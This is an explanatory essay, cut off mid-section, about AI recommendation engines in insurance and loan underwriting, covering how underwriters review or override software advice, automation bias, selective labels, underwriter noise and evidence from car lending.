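# AI recommendations in underwriting: productivity, accuracy and over-reliance

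## What underwriters decide and how AI recommendations enter their work

Underwriting is deciding whether to take on a risk and on what terms. An insurance underwriter reads an application and then declines it, accepts it, or offers cover at a certain price with certain conditions. In lending, a loan officer often does the same work. Lenders have given their staff recommendation engines since the 1990s, and insurers have done so more recently. This software ranks applications, scores their risk, or proposes a decision, a price or a limit. A person must usually approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect, which the industry calls having a human in the loop. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override.

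The software is meant to make underwriting faster and more consistent, while the underwriter catches its mistakes. Whether that works depends a good deal on when the underwriter gets the recommendation and what information they can still see at that point.

US mortgage lenders were the first to adopt automated recommendations. In the early 1990s, people still underwrote most American mortgages by hand, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (2025). In 1993 the lender Countrywide rolled out a system with rules its developers had derived from watching expert underwriters decide. Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released Loan Prospector in 1995, with rules that drew on statistics of how past loans had performed. Its counterpart Fannie Mae at first mostly automated its existing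 manual guidelines. For most conventional applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and a "caution" loan could still be approved after an underwriter reviewed it by hand. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that automation cut the time from application to closing by only about four days, and they conclude that the new lending rules mattered far more than the faster processing. The most recent addition is generative AI, which reads and writes ordinary prose. The large American insurer AIG spent 2025 building it into its core underwriting, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026).

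### From the broker's email to the quote

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) presents a prototype that drafts recommendations for underwriters. One test case is a 15-unit apartment building from 1970 with few past claims and, according to an inspection report, its original wiring. Suppose the owner wants property insurance and a broker emails an insurer.

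The email carries a submission, the package of documents and data with which a broker applies for commercial cover. For a large account, Nomad Data's *Automated Broker Submission Triage for Large Commercial Accounts*, a vendor's guide, lists statements of values (what the buildings and contents are worth), loss runs (the record of past claims), standard application forms, engineering reports and site plans. Software first turns these documents into data fields such as address, year of construction, number of units and past losses. In Roy and Singh's design, the underwriter can trace every fact back to its source document, so she can check the wiring by opening the inspection report, but she still needs a reason to do so.

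Extraction errors can carry through to the final decision. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a prototype that takes a commercial submission from raw documents to a decision. Its strictest rules run as ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, but that input comes from the extraction step. If that step records 1 unit where the form has 15, the rule on apartment buildings passes the file. A file that clears every check in the prototype goes from intake to final decision without anyone handling it, so the error might go unnoticed.

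The next step is a check against the insurer's appetite, meaning the kinds of risk it wants. Singh and Bhowmick give five rules for commercial property. Three are hard stops, which send the file to a person however confident the system is: a wood-frame building of more than three storeys, more than $10 million of insured value at one location, and a residential building with more than four units. The other two only produce warnings: past claims above 70% of premiums, and an unrenovated building more than 40 years old. The apartment building trips the rule on units and probably the one on age. A warning doesn't stop the file, but it lowers the system's confidence score and goes into the audit trail. The underwriter can see which rule fired and may decide to take the building anyway, but changing the rule is up to the insurer.

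Software may also determine when, or whether, anyone opens a file. Lexington, the AIG company that writes risks outside the standard market, received 300,000 new-business submissions in 2024 and turned about 2% of them into policies, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG* (2025). AIG's chief executive has said that the company cannot get to all the submissions it receives, Reinsurance News reported. Some of its underwriters therefore start the day with a queue of submissions that software has already "ingested, reviewed and prioritized", according to Carrier Management (2025). An underwriter may be able to open a file near the bottom, but the queue is meant to keep her working mostly on those near the top.

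AIG's executives described software that estimates a submission's propensity to bind, which is the chance that it becomes a policy. This differs from the chance that the policy will make money, so an insurer that sorted its queue only by propensity to bind could improve its sales without learning anything about its risks.

If an underwriter does open the apartment file, she will probably find a risk score. Singh and Bhowmick's prototype scores the risk before it applies the rules. Three separate agents (language-model programs, each with its own task and data sources) rate the property, its location and the business as low, medium, high or decline. The property rating is meant to draw on flood maps and wildfire data, though the prototype uses synthetic stand-ins. Another model then merges the ratings. For privacy reasons, it receives only the scores, not the documents, so a detail that the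 first three agents missed cannot affect the merged score. An underwriter who looks only at that score can't catch the omission either, but she can go back to the file and check.

Price and terms follow the score. A pricing model produces a technical price, which is the premium that should cover expected claims, costs and the required return. The software may propose a range around that price, along with deductibles, limits and conditions. For the apartment building in Roy and Singh's test, the system's first draft recommended offering cover at a discount and did not require new wiring. A second language-model role, a critic instructed to look for errors, then flagged the wiring and cited the insurer's guideline on electrical systems in buildings from before 1980. The revised draft kept the discount but required an electrical update within a year. A human underwriter working independently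 had reached the same terms.

The underwriter then sees a recommendation to bind (put the cover in force), decline or refer, along with the evidence, citations and any unresolved flags. She can question the system in a chat window before she decides whether to accept, modify or override its advice. She might, for example, insist on new wiring before any discount. In *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026), an executive at the specialty insurer Hiscox calls the human yes or no "paramount".

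The last step is record-keeping. Roy and Singh's system logs the software's analysis, the underwriter's actions and the final decision. The software vendor Convr (2026) also keeps conversations with its assistant in the underwriting file. Such records help an insurer meet its legal duties to document how it uses AI, but they are weaker evidence that the underwriter reviewed the case. A log can show that she accepted a draft at 10:42, but not whether she read the inspection report first.

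### Rules, statistical scores and language models

People call all of this "AI", but the software comes in three quite different kinds, and each goes wrong in its own way.

A rule is a fixed condition, such as the limit of four residential units. Anyone can read it and see why it applied. Nothing outside the condition affects the result, so an excellent 15-unit building and a terrible one get the same treatment.

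A statistical score is based on past outcomes and can weigh many features against one another. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector reportedly accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income, if the rest of the application was strong enough. A simple cap on debt would have excluded them. However, Freddie Mac kept the algorithm proprietary, so lenders used it without seeing the decision rules. A score describes how similar cases turned out on average, so it cannot account for an unusual fact about a particular building that nobody entered as data.

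Language-model assistants are attractive mainly because they can read that odd fact in an inspection report, but they also make things up. Invented material, such as a monitored alarm system that appeared nowhere in the submission, was present in 11.3% of Roy and Singh's drafts without the critic and 3.8% with it. Results also depend on the prompts, the underlying model and how the system retrieves guideline text, as *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiment with small commercial policies. A well-argued paragraph recommending a discount may not rest on any loss experience, so the underwriter has to check whether it does.

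Real systems combine the three. Singh and Bhowmick use code for hard stops and language models for warnings, scores and prices. On 20 synthetic scenarios, every hard stop was correct, but the system decided only 70% of the scenarios correctly overall. The errors were concentrated in the rules that call for judgment. Twenty made-up cases can't establish a general error rate, but the pattern is about what one would expect.

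Any of these kinds of software may advise on a file or rank files. An underwriter who gets bad advice on the apartment building still has the documents and can disagree. But if the software ranks the building 4,000th in the queue and the broker places it elsewhere, the underwriter never gets that chance. The insurer's override statistics won't include the mistake, because there was no decision to override.

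### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation when a proper check would have shown the error. An underwriter over-relies by accepting the first draft for the apartment building, including its discount, without opening the inspection report. A later fire in the building is not evidence of over-reliance if the underwriter made a sound decision on sound information.

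Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting or discounting a correct recommendation. For example, the underwriter might strike out the wiring condition in the revised draft because the building has had few claims.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to favour automated output over information that contradicts it. This tendency produces over-reliance and leads to two sorts of error. In an error of action, the underwriter has read about the old wiring but grants the discount anyway because the software recommended it. In an error of omission, she doesn't look for a problem because the software raised no flag. One of Roy and Singh's cases could easily lead to an error of omission. The property had a daycare on site, which should have triggered a special underwriting rule, but neither the drafting model nor the critic fully recognised it. Roy and Singh name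 automation bias as a risk of their own design and recommend audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, an underwriter who once saw a badly wrong flood score might ignore all flood scores afterward, even though they would have been more accurate than her own estimates over several hundred accounts.

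Many overrides have reasons other than aversion. Underwriters often hold soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into data fields. The owner of a small business may explain why its cash flow collapsed last spring, or a broker may phone to say he has seen an electrician's contract to start work on an apartment building next month. An override based on such information can be right even when the score was a sound assessment of the available data, but in the log it looks the same as an override made out of stubbornness.

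### Four outcomes that people confuse

Claims that AI "improves underwriting" can refer to any of four results.

Time per file is the easiest measure to take and the most common in company announcements. Zurich's UK business reports a 78% cut in processing times, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *Zurich cuts commercial underwriting time by 78% with AI*. Such percentages depend heavily on the starting point. Singh and Bhowmick put manual processing of a typical submission at about 40 minutes: 10 for reading documents, 15 for looking up outside data, 10 for checking rules and 5 for writing the record. Roy and Singh start from 120 minutes and get down to about 30, including the underwriter's review. The four days that automation saved in mortgages aren't comparable with these figures, because time from application to closing includes waiting.

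AIG told analysts that Lexington had passed 370,000 submissions without extra staff. That figure measures volume and gives little indication of how closely a person looked at each submission. Coverager's *AIG AI* reports that the share of submissions that become policies rose by 35% in AIG's middle-market property business. That share measures sales, and an insurer can raise it by charging too little.

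Accuracy in research prototypes usually means agreement with experts. Roy and Singh tested their system on 500 cases, counting an answer as correct if it matched the decision experienced underwriters had reached. They report 96% accuracy with the critic and 92% without it. The manual process scores 100% by definition, so software cannot outperform the experts on this measure. If the experts share a mistaken judgment, software that repeats it is marked correct.

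Insurers ultimately care about later losses, usually measured by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Roy and Singh acknowledge that they did not measure it. Doing so would have been hard because claims take time to arrive, a single large fire can outweigh all the other claims in a small group of policies, and declined applications never produce a loss figure for comparison.

An underwriter can do very well on some of these measures and badly on others. One who accepted every draft unread would work very quickly and handle many cases. If the drafts matched expert opinion 96% of the time, her decisions would too. The cost of the remaining 4% would show up only in the claims.

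### Why so much of the evidence comes from lending

Lending is a convenient place to study AI recommendations in underwriting. Loans have a clear outcome, repayment or default, and defaults usually appear sooner than many liability claims. Lenders also make many similar decisions, and in the United States the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act gives researchers loan-level data, which Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used.

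Insurance outcomes can take much longer to appear than lending outcomes. AIG's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, puts commercial property under "Property & Short Tail" and general liability under casualty. A short tail means that claims appear and settle fairly soon. If the apartment building catches fire, the insurer will probably know within days, whereas a tenant's injury claim against the owner can take years to arrive and settle. A two-year study may therefore capture a good part of what matters in lending but could miss most of it in liability insurance. Even in property, serious fires are so rare that two years without one are little evidence of whether an underwriter judged a particular building well.

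Mortgage and commercial insurance underwriters also make different decisions. Most prime mortgage lenders in the 1990s charged everyone a similar rate, so underwriters mainly decided whether to approve the loan. Commercial insurers compete on price and on terms and conditions, and their underwriters often negotiate both with brokers. Cognizant's *Inside the Future of Insurance* (2026), which is vendor marketing and therefore weak evidence, describes property renewals in the London market that take weeks of back-and-forth. Negotiation makes it harder to tell why an insurance underwriter overrode a recommendation. If the software recommends a $50,000 premium and the policy sells for $46,000, the underwriter may have distrusted the model, or she may have trusted it but lowered the price because the broker had a cheaper quote.

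Lending results should therefore apply best to small, standardised policies, where the insurer sets the price and the customer accepts or declines it. They are a much poorer guide to specialty insurance, where the Hiscox executive told Davis that no two accounts are the same.

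## When a human reviewer improves on a recommendation, and when not

Reviewing a recommendation takes an underwriter time but changes the decision only when she disagrees with it. The value of her review therefore depends on how often her overrides are right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove when a person and an algorithm make better yes-or-no decisions together than either would alone. They assume that the final decision follows the two whenever they agree, and that the algorithm is more accurate on average. The pair then does better than either member if, and only if, overrides of the algorithm are right more often than wrong. This is because each correct override adds one right answer to the algorithm's total, and each mistaken override removes one.

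A reviewer can be less accurate than the software overall and still be useful, as long as she chooses well which recommendations to override. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a broken leg. A formula may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a man broke his leg yesterday should ignore its prediction for him. In underwriting, the equivalent might be an electrician's contract that the broker mentioned on the phone.

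People often think they have found a good reason to override a recommendation when they haven't. Campagner and colleagues compared their theorem with seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the doctors or the AI alone, and in all three the doctors were already slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors' overrides made the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. For instance, radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

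Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. But their counts suggest that stubbornness did far more damage than deference, since the radiologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. However, the radiologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may well have made them stubborn, whereas underwriters usually see the recommendation first. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI. The studies are decent evidence that the quality of overrides matters, but they don't show whether underwriters tend to defer too much or too little.

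### A worked example

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 submissions for small commercial policies, and 100 of them are bad risks that it should decline. Its AI system flags 80 of the bad risks and 90 of the 900 good ones. It recommends accepting the other 830, of which 20 are bad.

An underwriter now checks all 830. Working independently of the engine, she catches 70% of bad risks and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. She removes 14 of the 20 bad risks the engine missed and rejects 81 of the 810 good ones. Only 14 of her 95 overrides are right, and the share of correct decisions falls from 89% to about 82%.

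Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost an insurer more than others. If the reviewer works for free, her check pays when avoiding 14 bad risks saves more than the profit lost on 81 good customers. A bad risk must then cost at least 5.8 times the profit on a good one, or about $2,900 if a good policy earns $500. If her time costs $100 a file, the check costs $83,000, and a bad risk must cost more than about $8,800.

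If she properly checks only a fifth of the files, chosen more or less at random, and clicks through the rest, she removes on average 2.8 bad risks and turns away 16.2 good ones. She still turns away 5.8 good risks for each bad one she removes, so the partial check is worthwhile under the same conditions as the full one, but it brings only a fifth of the benefit. An insurer that counts all 830 files as reviewed will think it has the protection of the full check.

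The reviewer would do much better if she could choose a fifth of the files that contained most of the bad risks. If the 166 files with the engine's least certain recommendations contained 12 of the 20 bad risks, she would catch 8.4 of them and turn away 15.4 good ones. Her review would then save money, before counting her time, if a bad risk cost more than 1.8 times as much as a lost good one.

She could also spend her time on the 170 files that the engine wants to decline. There she would rescue 81 of the 90 good risks, at the price of letting 24 of the 80 bad ones back in. The same underwriter and the same software give very different results depending on how the insurer combines them:

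| Rule for declining | Bad risks accepted | Good risks turned away | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine decides alone | 20 | 90 | 890 |
| Underwriter decides alone | 30 | 90 | 880 |
| Decline if either objects | 6 | 171 | 823 |
| Decline only if both object | 44 | 9 | 947 |

Ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time, the best rule depends on how much a bad risk costs the insurer relative to the profit on a good one. If a bad risk costs less than about 3.4 times that profit, the insurer should decline an application only when both the engine and the reviewer object. Between 3.4 and 5.8 times, it should let the engine decide alone, and above 5.8 it should decline when either objects. An insurer that says only that a human reviews every decision hasn't disclosed which rule it uses or whether that rule suits its costs.

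Commercial underwriters have more options than this example allows, because they don't have to reject a file that worries them. An underwriter can accept the apartment building and require new wiring. If her worry is unfounded, the insurer may still keep the customer. A false alarm therefore costs the insurer less than it would cost a lender who can only approve or refuse, so checking is worthwhile in more cases.

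### The value of making different mistakes

The example generously assumed that the underwriter is as good at spotting the bad risks the engine missed as she is at spotting the others. Suppose she still catches 70 of the 100 bad risks but relies on much the same data as the engine, so that 66 of her 70 are among those it flagged. She now finds only 4 of the 20 that it missed. If she still turns away 81 good risks, a bad risk would have to cost about 20 times as much as a lost good one for her check to be worthwhile.

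Reading the recommendation first could produce this overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) separates people's accuracy on cases the AI gets right from their accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Assistance can raise the first and lower the second, leaving the average unchanged. An insurer that tested its underwriters with and without the engine might therefore find no change in their overall accuracy and wrongly conclude that the engine had not made them worse at catching its errors.

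*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a scheme for combining human and machine decisions, and its simulations also show that the benefit of combining them depends heavily on their independence. When people's choices closely resembled the machine's but only weakly resembled one another's, the scheme did not beat both the machine and a majority vote of people under any simulated conditions. That pattern is unlikely, since people whose choices all resemble one machine's will usually resemble each other too.

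The most obvious reason a reviewer's mistakes differ from the engine's is that she has information the engine lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a recommendation as what it adds to a person's existing knowledge if she uses it perfectly, and then subtracts a penalty for using it badly. The same reasoning applies to what a reviewer adds to the engine's information. A phone call about planned repairs adds a good deal if the engine has no record of it, while a second look at a flood map already included in the score adds very little, unless the engine misread the map.

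Information that both the engine and the reviewer have can even make the decision worse, because people tend to count it twice. Suppose 10% of similar apartment buildings are bad risks and old wiring triples the odds. The right estimate for a building with old wiring is then 25%. If the engine's score already reflects the wiring, an underwriter who reads about it in the inspection report and triples the odds again will arrive at 50%. She may then decline a building that she should have insured at the right price.

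In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

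In the model of Amin and colleagues, the harm from double-counting depends on how much of the same information the person and the AI use. If they know mostly different things, even a person who double-counts the shared information benefits from the advice. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the employer should withhold it until the AI improves. With a large overlap, assisting the person is never the best choice, and the employer should switch directly from the unaided person to the AI once the AI is good enough. These conclusions assume that people never learn to stop double-counting. That seems too pessimistic for underwriters who get good training on what goes into a score, but the risk of double-counting is a reason to tell them what the score includes.

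### Why attention falls as the engine improves

So far the underwriter has checked whatever files she was given. In practice she decides how carefully to look. A check pays if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that she catches the error, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the check. For simplicity this leaves out the good risks she would wrongly reject, which would make checking less attractive.

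With q = 0.7, L = $5,000 and c = $100, a check gains $350 on average if the engine is wrong in 10% of files, well above its $100 cost. At an error rate of 2%, it gains only $70, so the reviewer should skip it. The break-even error rate is about 2.9%. In the example, 20 of the 830 unflagged files were bad, or 2.4%, so checking all of them would lose money with these values. A reviewer who stops reading files closely as the engine improves therefore isn't necessarily lazy or biased.

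In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid ordinary Americans to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the chance that each one was. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a 50% chance. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they got 62% right, clearly better than a coin toss. When the AI was confident, they did worse than they would have by copying its answer, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Putting in less effort made their judgments only modestly worse.

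The case for sending people the uncertain files is therefore fairly good, but it weakens as models improve. In the same study, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly, replaced the original GPT-4o, which classified 73.3% correctly. The share of statements best left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. They did not rerun the experiment, so the calculation assumes that participants would respond to the new model's estimates as they had to the old one's. I wouldn't apply the 0.4 figure to commercial underwriting, because the fact-checkers had no one like a broker to call.

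How often software should give advice also depends on how people use it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) examines this in hiring. If people follow advice selectively, so that it corrects more of their mistakes than it creates, the software should give advice in more cases. If they follow it whether or not they were about to make a mistake, dividing the cases between person and software works best.

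The value of q matters as much as the engine's error rate, and it may be much lower than 0.7. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a more general version of the checking rule and shows how to estimate its terms from work records. In its example, a clinician read 38 cases and got 17 right alone. The AI got 14 right, and the clinician using the AI got 15 right in about a third less time. The paper's model implies that the clinician caught roughly 9% of the AI's errors, a q of about 0.09. One clinician and 38 cases are too few to generalize from, but at that q, a $100 check to avoid a $5,000 loss would be worth its cost only if the engine was wrong in more than a fifth of files.

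### The underwriter's loss and the insurer's

The L in the underwriter's own calculation is probably smaller than the insurer's, so she may stop checking while checks are still worthwhile for the insurer. She doesn't pay the claim. A bad policy may cost her part of a bonus, and with liability cover she may have changed jobs before anyone finds out. If she followed the engine, she also has an excuse. She also bears most of the burden of checking, since every file she reads slowly leaves her further behind on her queue.

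Suppose a missed bad risk costs the insurer $5,000, but the reviewer treats it as a $2,000 loss. Checking a file costs $100 and catches 70% of the recommendation engine's errors. When the engine is wrong in 10% of files, a check is worth $140 to her, so she does it. Errors remain in 3% of files and cost the insurer an average of $150 a file, for a total of $250 including the check. If the engine improves and is wrong in only 6% of files, a check is worth $84 to her, so she stops. All the errors then go through, at an average cost of $300 a file. The insurer is $50 a file worse off with the better engine. If she had kept checking, the cost would have fallen to $190.

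Huang and colleagues also find in their model that a more capable AI can lead people who are poor at checking to delegate too much. Small changes can make people switch abruptly from doing the work by hand to accepting the AI's output unread. The model assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements. An underwriter who expects to lose her job over one visible mistake might check more than her employer would like.

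*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employee who chooses how hard to search for the best option while an AI searches too. In one simple version, she and the firm want the same option, but she alone bears the effort. Without the AI, she works hard enough to find the option every time. With an AI that finds it half the time, she cuts her effort until she also finds it half the time, and together they succeed in only 75% of cases. The firm might then prefer a less reliable AI, or none. The employee's perfect record without the AI is due to the numbers chosen, but her incentive to ease off doesn't depend on them, and Dell'Acqua later tested it in an experiment with recruiters. Theorists have also studied a milder remedy, which is to show people a simplified score.

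Insurers could try to help reviewers catch more errors by paying a bonus for accuracy or making corrections easier. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas with 2,784 online participants who checked AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses had no consistent effect, though they might work better as part of someone's annual pay than they did for crowd workers on a short task. The finding about corrections is more worrying for insurers, because many systems let underwriters accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for every override.

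### Errors in files nobody opens

Ranking removes the check altogether. For a file that the underwriter never opens, q is zero, so no amount of skill or motivation helps.

In the worked example, suppose the engine puts its 170 flagged files at the bottom of the queue instead of recommending that the reviewer decline them. If she read them, she would accept 81 of the 90 good risks among them. If she runs out of time before she reaches them, she accepts none of those good risks, however well she judges the files at the top. Unless someone reads a sample of the unread files, the insurer cannot tell how many good risks it lost.

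The ranking can also confirm itself, because an unopened submission never becomes a policy. If the insurer later retrains its propensity-to-bind model on which submissions became policies, without recording which ones anyone read, the model will learn that submissions like the unopened ones rarely bind and will rank similar ones even lower.

### Missing outcomes and retraining

Insurers see claims only from the risks they accept. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the standard example, which is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up for trial.

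A reviewer who rejects too many risks looks better than she is when the outcomes of rejected risks are missing. In the example, the insurer would have accepted 830 risks before the full check, 2.4% of them bad. After the check it accepts 735, of which 6, or 0.8%, are bad. Its loss ratio will probably improve, and the reviewer's manager will be pleased. Nobody sees that 81 of her 95 rejections were mistakes, because those customers are now with other insurers.

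A reviewer may never find out whether she or the machine decides better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, examines whether someone who supervises a machine and concentrates on making the best choice in each case can ever learn this. The setting itself can prevent it, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, ESMT Berlin's summary of the research. A reviewer who keeps overriding a better machine may therefore do so because she never gets the evidence that would change her mind, even if she has no aversion to algorithms.

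Even the outcomes that insurers do observe can mislead them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that past decisions influence the outcomes on which developers later train their models. Suppose an underwriter requires new wiring in 50 old buildings and none of them burns down. If the data record the original wiring but not her requirement, a new model will learn that old wiring is safe. Soft information causes a similar problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the person who selects cases may know things that the data omit. If the underwriter accepted only old buildings whose owners had already hired an electrician, their good record is little evidence that other old buildings are safe.

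Lenders have tried for years to account for not knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid, with limited success. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tried to improve credit scores by inferring those outcomes and found only modest potential. They found correcting how lenders evaluate the scores much more promising. The problem is probably harder for insurers, because some claims arrive so late.

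Another approach is to fill in missing outcomes with the decisions on which experts consistently agree, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes. This is reasonable when the experts decided separately, but if they all worked from the same engine's recommendations, their agreement may only show that they followed them.

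Beck and colleagues warn that when people accept flawed suggestions, retraining on those decisions embeds the errors in the next generation of models. The underwriter who properly checks a fifth of the 830 files and otherwise follows the engine overrides it about 19 times in 1,000. She and the engine therefore agree on 98% of submissions, although only about 88% of the final decisions are correct. An insurer that measures accuracy by agreement with its underwriters, as Roy and Singh did in their prototype, would put it at 98%. Claims may eventually expose some of the 17 bad risks she accepted, but until then those files remain in the training data as examples of what to accept.

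## Underwriters and algorithms tested separately

An underwriter's overrides are more likely to help if she is about as good as the software, so it is useful to know how each performs alone. Software has outperformed people by a fair margin on car loans in ordinary times. The evidence from commercial insurance is mostly about how much underwriters disagree with one another and how often software agrees with them, which is much less useful than knowing whose policies make money.

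### How much underwriters disagree

In 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a colleague ran what they call a noise audit at a large insurance company. Forty-eight underwriters read realistic summaries of the same risks and set a premium for each, as they would at work (Kahneman and Sibony, 2021, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*). The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same risk, but the typical difference was 55%.

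The researchers calculated that figure by dividing the gap between two underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. If one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700, the gap is $7,200, the average is $13,100, and the difference is 55%. A typical pair at this company differed by that much, although Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* uses these two premiums to illustrate an especially wide gap. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the 55% is a median, so about half the pairs were even further apart.

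The executives' low estimate was typical. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary, the median answer was also 10%. An underwriter rarely sees what a colleague would have charged for the same file, so nobody notices the differences. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial firm that discovered the problem by accident when a longtime customer sent the same application to two of its offices. The quotes were so different that the customer went to a competitor.

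Kahneman overstated the audit's findings when he said the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" as far as assessing risk was concerned, in a 2018 interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Two underwriters could rank ten accounts in the same order of risk even if one charged 76% more for every account, and a manager could fix that difference with a single correction. However, Kahneman and Sibony say that the largest source of noise is usually disagreement about which cases are risky, which no single correction will fix.

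The cases, which concerned cover for financial firms against fraud, were also unusually hard. A small shop's property policy probably leaves less room for disagreement. Results from one unnamed insurer can't show how noisy underwriting is in general, but the gap between 10% and 55% is large enough to give other insurers good reason to run the same test.

Averaging the premiums of 12 underwriters would remove much of the noise but not all of it, contrary to Kahneman's suggestion. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so the averages of two panels of 12 would still differ by about 16%. Getting down to the 10% that the executives expected would take panels of about 30, more people than any insurer would pay to price one policy.

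Conventional software is perfectly consistent because the same inputs give the same price every time. But a pricing model could be perfectly consistent and still undercharge every old apartment building by 30%. The blogger Jason Collins points out that researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer. This makes a noise audit easy to run, but an insurer cannot use one to find out whether its software prices risks better than its underwriters do.

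A rough calculation indicates how accurate software would have to be to improve on underwriters. Suppose the underwriters' premiums follow a bell curve around the right price. If two of them typically differ by 55%, each typically misses the right price by about 39% (55% divided by the square root of two). A model that typically missed by 25% would then be a clear improvement, even though a 25% error sounds large. If the underwriters' average premium is also wrong, an even less accurate model could improve on them.

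Overpricing and underpricing by the same amount don't cost the insurer the same, though, as the book acknowledges in a passage quoted in Prospect's *Signal failure*. Suppose the right premium is $13,100, which would earn the insurer a profit of $650. An underwriter who quotes $16,700 will probably lose the customer and the $650 profit. One who quotes $9,500 will probably win the customer but charge $3,600 too little. Since brokers look for cheap quotes, an insurer whose quotes are noisy tends to sell the policies it has underpriced.

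One executive put the yearly cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to strategy+business. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman spoke of billions. Both figures are guesses from inside the company. Kahneman added that the company probably survived because its competitors were noisy too.

Insurance Thought Leadership proposes that software suggest a range of prices, which would at least prevent the most extreme quotes. That seems sensible, but the range would make underwriters' quotes more alike even if it was wrong. If all 48 underwriters accepted the same wrong price without checking it, the noise in their quotes would fall to zero. An insurer that measured only consistency after introducing recommendations would count this over-reliance as a success.

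### Car loans decided by people or by software

Loans allow a much better test, because researchers can see who repaid. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013, the lender launched software that made lending decisions without an underwriter. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships to either the software or an underwriter, with equal probability, and these applications produced roughly 140,000 loans.

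Loans that people underwrote had a profitability of 26.4%, and the software's loans were 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more profitable. The software's loans also had interest rates 0.44 points higher, yet its borrowers were 1.6 points (6.8%) less likely to default. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so many of the borrowers were risky.

This is strong evidence, but applications were randomly assigned, while profits come only from the roughly 7% of applications that became loans. Dealers send a customer's application to several lenders, so this lender had to approve the customer and then win the business. Because the software set higher rates, it may have lost some customers an underwriter would have won. If it made 10.2% more per loan but wrote 15% fewer loans, total profit would have fallen by about 6%. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of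 the Machines*, notes that ideal data would also include the rejected applicants, partly to confirm that the two groups started out alike.

Jansen and colleagues could at least adjust for visible differences between the loans. After they accounted for the borrower's credit record, the loan's size and length, the dealer and the car, the software's advantage was still 2.4 points in profit and grew to 2.1 points in defaults. The software seems to have chosen or priced loans better in ways that these adjustments don't capture.

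### Bad incentives or hard files

This is partly because the underwriters had reasons to make poor loans. According to Indarte, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter could therefore gain by getting a weak application approved.

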